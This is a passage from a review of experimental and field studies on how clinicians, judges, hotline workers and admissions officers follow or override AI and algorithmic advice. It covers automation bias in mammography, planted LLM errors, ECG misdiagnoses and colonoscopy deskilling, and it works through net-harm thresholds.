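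The evidence that participants over-relied on the low-accuracy answers is also weaker than it looks. Physicians rated whether each answer was accurate with "yes", "maybe" or "no", and an answer with three "maybe" votes and one "yes" still went into the low-accuracy group. Some of these answers were therefore doubtful rather than wrong. Still, participants considered nearly nine in ten of the low-accuracy answers valid, which suggests that they often missed weaknesses that physicians noticed.

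In a further experiment, 100 people read the same kinds of answers, labelled as coming from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI. The label generally made little difference, but people trusted high-accuracy AI answers more when they thought a doctor had written them. For low-accuracy answers, the doctor label had no detectable effect on trust. Lay people can thus prefer a doctor and still trust an AI's mistakes too much, particularly if they don't know or don't care who wrote the answer.

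### How far the laboratory effect carries into medicine

The preference for algorithms in the experiments by Logg and colleagues does not seem to extend to medical advice. Doctors made about the same decisions whether the advice was labelled as coming from AI or a human, while patients and the public usually rated human advice higher. The human advisers' expertise can't fully explain this, because lay people judging fractures agreed with advice from AI no more often than with advice from other participants.

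The task may matter too. These medical experiments asked people for ratings or for a decision to accept or reject advice, rather than for a revised numerical estimate. A small change in the weight people give a source may not change a rating or a decision. A doctor revising an estimate of a patient's risk might still show the laboratory effect.

Clinicians can follow wrong AI advice even when they don't show algorithm appreciation. Radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment gave the AI lower ratings but still accepted about half of the wrong suggestions. A hospital therefore can't assume that doctors who say they are sceptical of AI will catch the AI's mistakes.

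## Experiments that give clinicians wrong AI advice

Radiologists accepted about half of the wrong suggestions in the chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues. Wrong advice seems to have done more damage in a 2023 experiment that Dratsch, Chen and colleagues reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard grade of how suspicious the image looks. A purported AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its suggestions were right for the first ten, which served as training, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

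| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Correct overall, with 12 of 40 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |

The last column combines the other two. Accepting every AI suggestion would have given 70 percent accuracy, more than the first two groups achieved. Those groups were usually wrong when the AI was wrong, but they also disagreed with it in about a fifth of the cases where it was right.

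The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system before it began to make mistakes. A rating counted as correct only if it matched the exact category, so a wrong rating was not necessarily a missed cancer. Nobody read the mammograms without suggestions, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the 12 the radiologists would have rated correctly by themselves.

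### How often advice must be wrong to do net harm

Accuracy on wrong advice can't show whether an aid does more harm than good. That also depends on how often the advice is wrong and how well people do without it. Let r be a reader's accuracy when the advice is right, w their accuracy when it is wrong, u their accuracy with no advice, and e the share of advice that is wrong. Accuracy with the aid is then

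(1 − e)r + ew

and the aid does net harm when this falls below u, which happens when

e > (r − u) / (r − w).

The table applies the rates from the mammography experiment to other error rates, assuming readers would respond to right and wrong suggestions as they did in the experiment.

| Share of suggestions wrong | Accepting every suggestion | Inexperienced readers | Very experienced readers |
|---|---|---|---|
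| 5% | 95% | 77% | 80% |
| 10% | 90% | 74% | 79% |
| 30% | 70% | 62% | 71% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 64% |

Whether the aid did net harm depends on u, the readers' accuracy without it, which Dratsch and colleagues did not measure. If inexperienced readers would have rated 60 percent of the mammograms correctly on their own, the aid would lower their accuracy only if more than 33 percent of its suggestions were wrong. If they would have rated 70 percent correctly, the threshold would be 16 percent. At the experiment's error rate of 30 percent, the aid could therefore have done either a small net benefit or substantial net harm. The very experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions much better, but they may have had less to gain. If they would have rated 75 percent correctly on their own, an error rate above 20 percent would lower their accuracy.

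If only 5 percent of suggestions were wrong, the same behaviour would give the inexperienced readers a score of 77 percent, compared with 95 percent for the software alone. They would still accept most of the wrong suggestions, but they would lose far more accuracy by rejecting correct ones.

The formula also assumes that unaided readers do equally well on the cases the software gets right and the ones it gets wrong. If the software fails mainly on hard cases, people would have got many of those wrong anyway. For example, if inexperienced readers working alone would score 70 percent on the cases where the software is right but only 40 percent where it is wrong, a wrong suggestion lowers their accuracy by about 20 percentage points instead of 50, and the threshold for net harm rises from 16 to 32 percent. Readers would probably also change their behaviour as the error rate changed. Finally,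 a simple count of correct answers ignores the fact that a missed cancer is worse than a needless follow-up.

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, measured the benefit and possible harm of an AI assistant. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, based on 40 difficult cases. In a random selection of consultations, the assistant listened in and displayed possible diagnoses. In the rest, it ran hidden from the doctor.

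When the assistant was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched its wrong suggestion in 55.8 percent of consultations where they could see the suggestion and 38.8 percent where they couldn't. Over-reliance on visible suggestions can therefore account for only the 17-point difference, and even that could be due to chance. With the assistant, the share of consultations in which the doctor listed the right diagnosis among up to three rose from 62.3 to 74.6 percent, so it helped overall on these cases despite any harm from its mistakes. The benefit may be smaller in practice, because doctors without the assistant could not look anything up. The research team included staff of Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

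### Clinical experience

In the mammography experiment, wrong AI suggestions misled more experienced readers less, but even very experienced readers were wrong more than half the time when the AI was wrong. The groups differed most clearly when the AI suggested too high a category. In those cases, the researchers' measure of bias averaged 4.0 for inexperienced readers, 2.4 for moderately experienced ones and 1.2 for very experienced ones.

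A smaller experiment on brain scans included the unaided comparison that the mammography study lacked. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in 20 cases, once with AI and once without. Where the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the count fell from 18 to 14. For very experienced readers, it was 19 both times, which suggests that the false marks didn't sway them, although that group was probably just three people.

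Experience also affects what doctors gain from good advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) recruited 28 physicians at four levels, from doctors just out of residency to consultant specialists in blood diseases. Each diagnosed five real cases of rare blood disease, first alone, then with ten suggestions from OpenAI's o1 model, and again after reading its reasoning. The less experienced physicians became significantly more accurate, while the specialists did not. When the model's list left out the right diagnosis, physicians often did not improve, and some got worse.

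Inexperienced doctors follow AI advice more readily than experts do, which is not in itself a mistake, because people whose own judgment is less accurate should give advice more weight. Experts may follow the advice less often because their better knowledge of the images gives them a more accurate answer to compare it with, rather than because they are more critical of software.

That defence doesn't apply to people who stop looking. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71 to 39 percent when the AI missed the cancer. The readers also fixated less often and looked for less time in those cases. Their misses resemble the errors of omission in the cockpit experiments.

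### Wrong labels that shape the evidence

Medical experience offers less protection when a doctor knows nothing about the disease. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians, using an invented disease and an experimental drug. Each physician saw 60 patients one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as "lowly sensitive". The physician chose whether to give each patient the drug and then learned whether that patient recovered.

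The classification was useless because the drug had the same effect in both groups. In the first experiment, which had 105 physicians, patients had a 70 percent chance of recovery with the drug and a 20 percent chance without it. In the second, which had 118 physicians, the chance was 70 percent with or without the drug, so the drug had no effect.

At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues defined the correct answer as the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug. The patient numbers in the table follow from the average treatment rates and the programmed chances of recovery.

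| | Drug works: "highly sensitive" | Drug works: "lowly sensitive" | Drug useless: "highly sensitive" | Drug useless: "lowly sensitive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share given the drug | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Untreated patients, out of 30 | 3 | 13 | 7 | 19 |
| Recoveries after the drug | 19 | 12 | 16 | 8 |
| All recoveries, out of 30 | 19 | 14 | 21 | 21 |
| Average effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
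| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' own choices made the AI look right. They gave the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, and since the drug worked, more of those patients recovered. Anyone who remembered only how many people in each group got better would conclude that the AI had sorted them well. To discover the mistake, a physician had to compare only the treated patients, who recovered at the same rate in both groups. Because the wrong labels led physicians to give the drug less often to the 30 "lowly sensitive" patients, about five fewer of them recovered.

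When the drug was useless, equal numbers recovered in each group, but physicians' choices of whom to treat still made this hard to detect. A physician could learn that the drug did nothing only by seeing that untreated patients recovered as often as treated ones. Among the "highly sensitive", there were about seven untreated patients, compared with 16 recoveries after a dose. Physicians who treated more of the "lowly sensitive" patients also tended to rate the drug as more effective for that group. This fits the explanation, although some may have treated more patients because they already believed in the drug.

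The labels must have caused the difference in treatment between the groups, since nothing else distinguished the patients. But the physicians had no record of the AI's accuracy and no knowledge of the disease with which to check its classification. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable. Sixty patients were also too few for one physician to rule out a moderate difference in sensitivity. With about 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 15 percentage points in recovery rates about 30 percent of the time.

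Believing that a useless drug works is more obviously a mistake, but it isn't clear how much the AI contributed to it. People tend to overrate a treatment when most patients recover anyway, and the study had no comparison group of physicians who treated patients without the labels.

The physicians' opinion of AI did not explain their behaviour. In the first experiment, those who thought the classification was reliable, or who liked AI in general, did not distinguish more sharply between the two groups when deciding whom to treat. Vinas and colleagues had already found the same pattern of treatment and belief among anonymous internet users.

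### A language model with planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) report a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

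Physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 percent for those who received the planted errors. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases when the set contained no planted errors and 76.1 percent when it did.

Averages over all six cases understate the effect of an error in any one of them. If the planted errors did no harm in the three unaltered cases, and the cases were equally difficult, the physicians' first choice was right about 62 percent of the time when the advice was wrong. They therefore usually chose correctly despite the errors, but would have done so much more often with good advice.

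The trial had no group without AI, so it shows that doctors did worse with flawed advice than with sound advice, but not that they did worse than they would have without AI. It also does not show that the training failed, because every participant had received it and untrained doctors might have done worse.

### Sepsis advice that doctors adapted

Advice can also influence doctors who don't accept it. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied naturally occurring errors in a real model's recommendations. The model recommends a combination of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In the records of 6,928 patients, its choices appeared better overall than those of the patients' doctors. That advantage shrank or disappeared when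 patients had many abnormal test results or when plausible treatments differed widely.

The experiment used six complex cases, and each of the 228 US critical care physicians saw at least four of them. For each case, they chose among 14 to 16 treatment plans that five specialists had rated beforehand. Each physician saw only one type of AI advice and made one decision without any.

| Advice | Physicians chose a plan with the top rating | If they had always followed the advice |
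|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians given a single recommendation scored 56.3 percent, far better than if they had always followed it. But they could have scored about 47 percent by ignoring it, so the increase from 47 to 56.3 percent is a better test of whether the advice helped. That increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.077).

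The physicians also showed signs of over-reliance. Recommending a plan raised the share who chose that exact plan from 8.0 to 26.8 percent, and the rise did not differ significantly between good and poor recommendations. Among physicians who saw options to avoid, wrong warnings against good treatments cut the share who chose those treatments from 15.5 to 4.1 percent.

The new finding concerned neighbouring plans, which the AI had not mentioned but which were one step away from its recommendation, such as the same vasopressor with the next level of fluid. When the recommendation was poor, physicians chose a neighbouring plan 38.8 percent of the time, compared with 25.5 percent without AI. When it was good, they did so 21.3 percent of the time, compared with 48.7 percent without AI. The increase under poor advice could by itself be due to chance (p = 0.09), but the difference between the two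 patterns was highly significant. When the advice was poor, neighbouring plans were also much more likely than more distant plans to be among the best.

Sivaraman and colleagues think that a surprising recommendation made physicians reconsider the case and move part of the way towards the advice. One participant wrote that it felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision". This explanation is plausible but has little support, because only seven people said that the AI had made them think harder. A researcher who recorded only whether doctors accepted the recommendation would have counted these partial moves as rejections.

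### Under-reliance on accurate predictions

When software is more accurate than its users, they can lose more accuracy by discounting its advice than by following its mistakes. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists estimate the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays, with and without seeing an AI's estimates. The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the participants, judged against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

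Before starting, the radiologists read about the AI's performance and saw its output for 50 example patients. Only 16 percent of those who answered a survey afterwards considered the AI inaccurate. Seeing its predictions brought the radiologists' estimates 18 percent closer to the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average. An ideal combination of a radiologist's judgment and the AI's would have been more accurate than 86 percent of participants.

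To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how far each new prediction moved a radiologist's odds:

log-odds after advice = b × evidence from the AI + d × log-odds before advice

A person who correctly combines their own opinion with the AI's evidence has b and d both equal to 1. The radiologists weighted their own opinions roughly correctly but gave the AI's evidence too little weight, so b was below 1. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* estimates the same kind of underweighting in its own experiment.

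Radiologists who gave the AI's predictions too little weight would still have gained some accuracy, so underweighting cannot explain why the predictions sometimes made them less accurate. In the model that best fitted the data, radiologists also made the mistake of treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

An invented case shows how the mistakes combine. Suppose that 20 percent of patients have a condition, and that a radiologist studies an X-ray and puts this patient's chance at 10 percent. The AI predicts 40 percent. If that prediction were independent evidence, it would multiply the odds by about 2.7, since the normal rate is 20 percent, and raise her estimate to 23 percent. If the AI is responding to a shadow that she has already examined and correctly dismissed, its prediction adds nothing, and she should stay at 10 percent.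 Giving the AI's evidence half the weight in the formula would bring her to 15 percent, which is closer to the right estimate than 23 percent but still worse than no advice.

The AI's predictions made radiologists more accurate when the predicted probability of a condition was close to zero, and less accurate when it was in the middle of the range. The predictions also improved the accuracy of radiologists who had been uncertain and reduced the accuracy of those who had been confident that nothing was there. Radiologists under-relied on the AI overall, but it still misled them in some cases.

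*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) is often cited for a similar gap between what a model can do and what doctors gain from it. In the trial, 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six difficult written cases. Half could use GPT-4 and their usual reference sources, and the other half had only the usual sources. The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, an adjusted difference of 2 points (confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored a median of 92 percent.

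The physicians may have received worse answers than GPT-4 gave when it worked alone, because they wrote their own instructions, while the researchers had refined the ones used for GPT-4 alone. The published results also don't count how often physicians turned down good advice they had received, so the trial doesn't show that they saw excellent answers and rejected them. The score rewarded complete lists of findings for and against each diagnosis, which a language model produces easily and a hurried doctor may not. The 92 percent is also an imprecise estimate, since it comes from three runs on the same six cases.

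Later results are more mixed. Cusacovich and colleagues describe a randomized trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' decisions about patient care, and newer work suggesting that gains depend on training or on how doctors and AI work together. Their own trial also found an improvement. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians who received a language model's standard advice on radiology cases scored 5.0 points higher than those without it, but the plausible range for the difference was −1.8 to 11.8. In a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, reported by Medical Economics, teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone.

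That last comparison can show that a team is less accurate than the software alone, but not why. Doctors may overrule the software when it is right, never ask it the right question, or catch some of its errors but introduce more of their own.

### From test cases to patients

The experimenters chose high error rates partly for practical reasons. Dratsch and colleagues obtained 324 readings with a wrong suggestion from just 27 radiologists. With software that was wrong 3 percent of the time, they would have obtained about 32. But frequent errors may make doctors more cautious, and a doctor who has seen 200 correct suggestions may be less likely to check the next one. Doctors may therefore follow errors from more accurate software at different rates than they follow planted ones.

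The AI in these experiments is also out of date. The chest X-ray model in the study by Agarwal and colleagues dates from 2019, and the diagnostic trials mostly used GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Newer models are much more accurate, which makes a net benefit more likely and makes ignoring good advice more harmful. Their remaining mistakes may be harder to notice, but none of these trials tested that.

Written cases and simulations also leave out much of what might correct a mistake, such as further tests, colleagues and the patient's response to treatment. They leave out interruptions and fatigue too, which might make clinicians less likely to check the advice. In the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) judged that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or weak designs and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

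Sánchez found stronger evidence of benefit in breast screening. A Swedish trial of more than 105,000 women compared AI-supported reading with standard reading by two radiologists. With AI, radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and the reading workload fell by 44 percent. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI. Radiologists may still have followed some wrong suggestions, as they did in the laboratory, but at the software's real error rate any such mistakes did not cancel the gain in detection. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

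*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports another trial with real patients. To look for signs that doctors were copying the chatbot, it compared the clinical notes of physicians who had its assistance with those of physicians who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. Wholesale copying would probably have made the notes easier to tell apart, but their similarity doesn't show what the physicians did when the chatbot was wrong.

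## Evidence from automated advice in daily use

Studies of software that people use at work can reveal things that test cases leave out. At work, a wrong decision may hurt somebody, the same people see the software's output hundreds of times, and they often know things it doesn't, such as how a caller to a hotline sounded. With repeated use, people may come to trust the software more, ignore it more, or get worse at working without it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and found only 51 that dealt with such changes.

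Field evidence is harder to interpret because the right decision is often unknown, and a professional whose decision matches the software's output may have deferred to it or reached the same conclusion on her own. Some trials randomize use of the tool in ordinary care, as one did with computerized fetal heart monitoring. Without such a trial, researchers need another source of variation in what people saw, such as a software fault or a score cutoff.

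### College applications with one of two scores

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment at a highly selective US university during its 2021–22 admissions cycle. Admissions officers saw each application alongside a score from 1 to 10, based on a model's prediction of whether the university would admit the applicant. The university intended the score as a rough guide to which applications to read early or take care not to overlook, and did not use it to admit or reject anyone automatically.

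The researchers trained two models in the same way, one on the previous year's applications and the other on those of the previous two years. The models were about equally accurate, but they gave different scores to 73 percent of the 19,545 applicants. The researchers randomly chose which model's score the officers saw for each applicant. This let them test the effect of a better score without deliberately showing anyone a bad one.

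Of the 14,305 applicants whose two scores differed, the university admitted about 4.4 percent when officers saw the higher score and 4.0 percent when they saw the lower one. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). Larger gaps between the scores did not produce a more consistent effect. When the scores differed by five points, the higher score seemed to help applicants if it came from one model and hurt them if it came from the other.

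Arbitrary variation in the score therefore had little detectable influence on decisions, though the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The confidence interval excludes effects larger than about one percentage point, but there were so few places that an effect of that size would have raised an applicant's chance of admission by about a quarter. Nearly half of the differing scores were only one point apart, so officers also had little to respond to.

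The results also show why agreement is poor evidence of reliance. Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score, which Lee and colleagues take as a sign that the scores influenced decisions. But the rates would have risen in the same way even if the officers had never looked at the scores, because the models had learned to predict the university's decisions.

Random assignment identifies the effect of seeing one score instead of another, not the effect of having a score at all. Lee and colleagues point out that the officers may have largely ignored the scores, or used them while discounting small differences. Without a correct list of admissions, the experiment can't show whether the officers gave the scores the right weight.

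### Risk scores distorted by a software fault

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare hotline workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on county records. During the period studied, the tool also flagged a case as "mandatory" if it predicted a high risk that the child would be removed from home, and a worker then needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. A fault made some of the tool's inputs appear as zero, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated the scores the tool should have shown in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*.

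Workers investigated 66 percent of all flagged reports and 57 percent of those flagged by mistake. They overrode the other 43 percent of the mistaken flags, although overriding a flag required approval.

Workers were better at compensating for scores that were too low than for scores that were too high. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher and about 30 percent of the rest. When social workers visited the families, they opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15 percent of the second. Workers showed little sign of noticing scores that were too high, except at the top of the range.

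Comparisons of reports with the same displayed score but different correct scores show that workers clearly used information besides the score. Testing whether the wrong scores influenced them requires comparing reports with the same correct score but different displayed scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues made a comparison of this kind among reports that should have carried the flag, and found that workers investigated about the same share whatever score they saw.

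That is encouraging, but the fault did not affect reports at random, so the affected reports may have differed from the rest in other ways. The recalculated scores could also reflect information the county recorded after the call, such as a change in who was suspected of harming the child. This could make the workers' decisions look better informed than they were, although De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes mattered less than the false zeros.

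The workers took the tool into account. They investigated about 45 percent of reports both before and after its introduction, but the rate rose from 58 to 71 percent for reports that met the criterion for the flag. They could look up the records that the tool had misread, and they had learned the job before it existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers hired later, who had never worked without a score, would correct as many errors.

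### Judges who had other aims

In 2002, Virginia began using a risk score statewide in sentencing people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offenses. The score was meant to divert the lowest-risk quarter of eligible offenders from jail or prison. If a defendant scored below a cutoff, a ticked box on the judge's form recommended an alternative punishment.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants just below and just above the risk-score cutoff. The two groups were similar in age, offense and criminal record, so a sudden difference in their sentences should come from the algorithm's recommendation. Those just above the cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23 percent longer.

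Judges therefore responded to the recommendation, but they followed it in only 44 percent of the cases where it appeared. That figure overstates its influence, because some of those defendants would have received a lenient sentence without it. Most convictions also came from guilty pleas, in which prosecutors had a large say over the sentence, so the decisions were not the judges' alone.

A judge could also follow the recommendation without believing the score was accurate. Judges had to justify in writing any sentence outside the state's guidelines, but a lighter punishment counted as within them when the box was ticked. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a low score offered some protection from criticism if the person committed another crime.

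Judges' departures from the score are just as ambiguous. Being under 30 added 13 points to a defendant's score, more than the 9 points for five or more previous adult incarcerations. But courts traditionally treat youth as a reason for leniency, because they consider young people less culpable. A judge might agree that a 19-year-old was likely to reoffend and still choose probation. If judges had followed every recommendation, the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, but it rose by 4.

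Stevenson and Doleac also compared eligible defendants with ineligible ones before and after the score's introduction. This comparison estimates the overall effect of adopting the tool if sentences for the two groups would have changed in parallel without it. They found no change in how many eligible defendants went to jail or prison, and no robust evidence that fewer reoffended. Judges also seemed to use the score less over time. They may have had good reason to give it little weight, because even under ideal conditions such predictions explained less than 3 percent of the variation in reoffending.

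Sentences for rape became about 24 percent shorter after a separate score for sex offenders was introduced, even though the score could only raise the recommended maximum sentence. Judges may have taken the lack of a warning as reassurance. Stevenson and Doleac favor a political explanation, in which a low score made leniency easier to defend.

### Electrocardiograms that wrongly showed atrial fibrillation

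Some field evidence comes from medical cases in which experts can establish the right answer afterwards. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, and most modern ECG machines suggest a diagnosis. One possible diagnosis is atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that increases the risk of stroke. Doctors often treat it with anticoagulants, which reduce clotting but can cause serious bleeding.

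*Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (Bogun, Anh and colleagues, 2004) rechecked hospital ECGs that a computer had read as atrial fibrillation. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (Lindow, Kron and colleagues, 2019) did the same in Swedish primary care and included atrial flutter, a related rhythm with the same anticoagulant treatment.

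| | Bogun and colleagues | Lindow and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ECGs with the computer diagnosis | 2,298, from 1,085 patients | 988, one per patient |
| Wrong computer diagnoses | 442 ECGs (19%), from 382 patients | 89 ECGs (9%) |
| Doctor did not correct the error | 92 of 382 patients (24%) | 36 of 77 patients with a recorded reading (47%) |
| Inappropriate treatment | 39 patients, with drugs including anticoagulants | 12 patients, with anticoagulants |

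In the hospital study, 90 patients also had unnecessary tests, and 43 received a final diagnosis of intermittent atrial fibrillation based on the mistaken reading. None of the 12 Swedish patients had a major bleed, but a false diagnosis can stay in a patient's records and affect later treatment. Lindow and colleagues suggest that primary care doctors corrected fewer errors because their work covers too many fields for them to be expert ECG readers. The error was corrected in all nine cases where someone consulted a cardiologist.

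Some of these doctors might have made the same mistake without the computer. Lindow and colleagues describe a randomized trial by Tsai and colleagues in which medical residents read ECGs with and without the computer's diagnosis. When the diagnosis was wrong, the residents read 48 percent of the ECGs correctly with it and 57 percent without it. When it was right, they read 68 percent correctly with it and 53 percent without it.

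Wrong computer readings thus lowered the residents' accuracy by 9 percentage points, but the residents would have misread many of those ECGs anyway. Right readings raised it by 15 points. With effects of this size, the computer would lower overall accuracy only if more than about 62 percent of its readings were wrong, far above the error rates in the table. Even so, correct readings for other patients do not help a patient who takes anticoagulants unnecessarily because of a wrong one.

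Both field studies started with ECGs on which the computer had reported atrial fibrillation. They therefore show errors of commission, but not how often doctors missed atrial fibrillation because the computer had not reported it.

### Colonoscopy and the loss of skill

Using software for months may also affect how well people work without it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor looks. Sánchez describes two randomized trials in which AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma, from 40.4 to 54.8 percent in one and from 20.3 to 29.1 percent in the other.

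*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centers in the three months before and the three months after AI came into routine use there. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 28.4 percent of procedures before (226 of 795) and 22.4 percent after (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

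The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so some other change over those months could explain the fall. Sánchez mentions seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients. The mix matters because, according to HMP Global Learning Network, the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over as in younger ones, and 1.8 times as high in men as in women. In an analysis that included age and sex, exposure to AI was still associated with lower odds of detection (odds ratio 0.69, 0.53 to 0.89), though the analysis could not adjust for differences that nobody recorded.

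A commentary in the journal that published the study, quoted in a media release on Scimex, called it the "first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling". But in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

A later Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after its removal. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters. (A polyp is any such growth, including an adenoma.)

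| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from where it had started. For the experienced doctors, who are the better match for the Polish group, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the original odds (0.76 to 1.12). Given that range, a fall as large as the Polish one is unlikely, but a fall of about 5 percentage points is still possible.

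The two studies also measured different things. In the first randomized trial that Sánchez describes, AI mostly helped doctors find small adenomas, including many of 5 millimeters or less. Pedersen and colleagues did not count polyps smaller than 5 millimeters, so they could have missed a decline in finding them. The Polish doctors were also working without AI while their centers still used it routinely, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. A doctor used to seeing markers on the screen may search less carefully on a day without them, then recover once they are removed permanently. If so, the Polish result would reflect a habit of attention more than a lasting loss of skill.

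In either case, this differs from over-reliance on a particular piece of advice, because the doctors had no AI advice during the procedures that Budzyń and colleagues counted. They could not have followed a wrong marker or mistaken a missing one for an all-clear. Ideally, a study would measure the "skilling effect" that Wang and Baiocchi define, which is the difference in outcomes between people who lose access to a tool after using it and people who never had it. The Polish study has only the first group and compares it with its own earlier results.

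A doctor who has lost skill and become less accurate may be right to follow the software more often. The loss of skill does harm when the software is unavailable or wrong.

Even if AI caused the entire Polish decline, it could still increase detection overall. With a gain of 9 to 14 percentage points in procedures with AI and a loss of 6 points in those without it, detection would rise if doctors used AI in more than about 30 to 40 percent of procedures. This estimate is rough because the gains and the loss come from different countries and patients.

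### Where professionals follow software and where they override it

The ECG studies match the laboratory findings most closely. Doctors left between a quarter and a half of the computer's false diagnoses uncorrected, and radiologists did no better with wrong suggestions in the chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues. Doctors with less specialist training also seem to have caught fewer errors, as in several experiments with planted errors.

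Hotline workers and judges overrode software more than those experiments suggest, and admissions officers responded little to which score they saw. The kind of task may explain part of this. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, where there is a truth to find, while most research on algorithm aversion concerns predictions of what people will do. A doctor and an ECG machine examine the same trace to answer the same question. But a hotline worker has heard details on the call that the software lacks, and a judge has to decide what someone deserves as well as what they might do next. The form of the output may also matter, since a printed diagnosis is a complete answer, while an admissions score is one of many items in an applicant's file. None of these studies varied the task or the form of the output, so they can't separate the two explanations.

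Frequent overrides also don't necessarily reflect good judgment. Lee and colleagues cite a study of bail in Kentucky, where judges were more likely to override a recommendation in favor of harsher conditions when the defendant was Black than when a comparable defendant was white. They also cite a study of the Allegheny hotline in which workers' discretion narrowed the racial gap. The difference between investigation rates for Black and white children was 9 percent with the workers' decisions and 20 percent under the algorithm alone.

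## Computer readings of the fetal heart and the decision to operate

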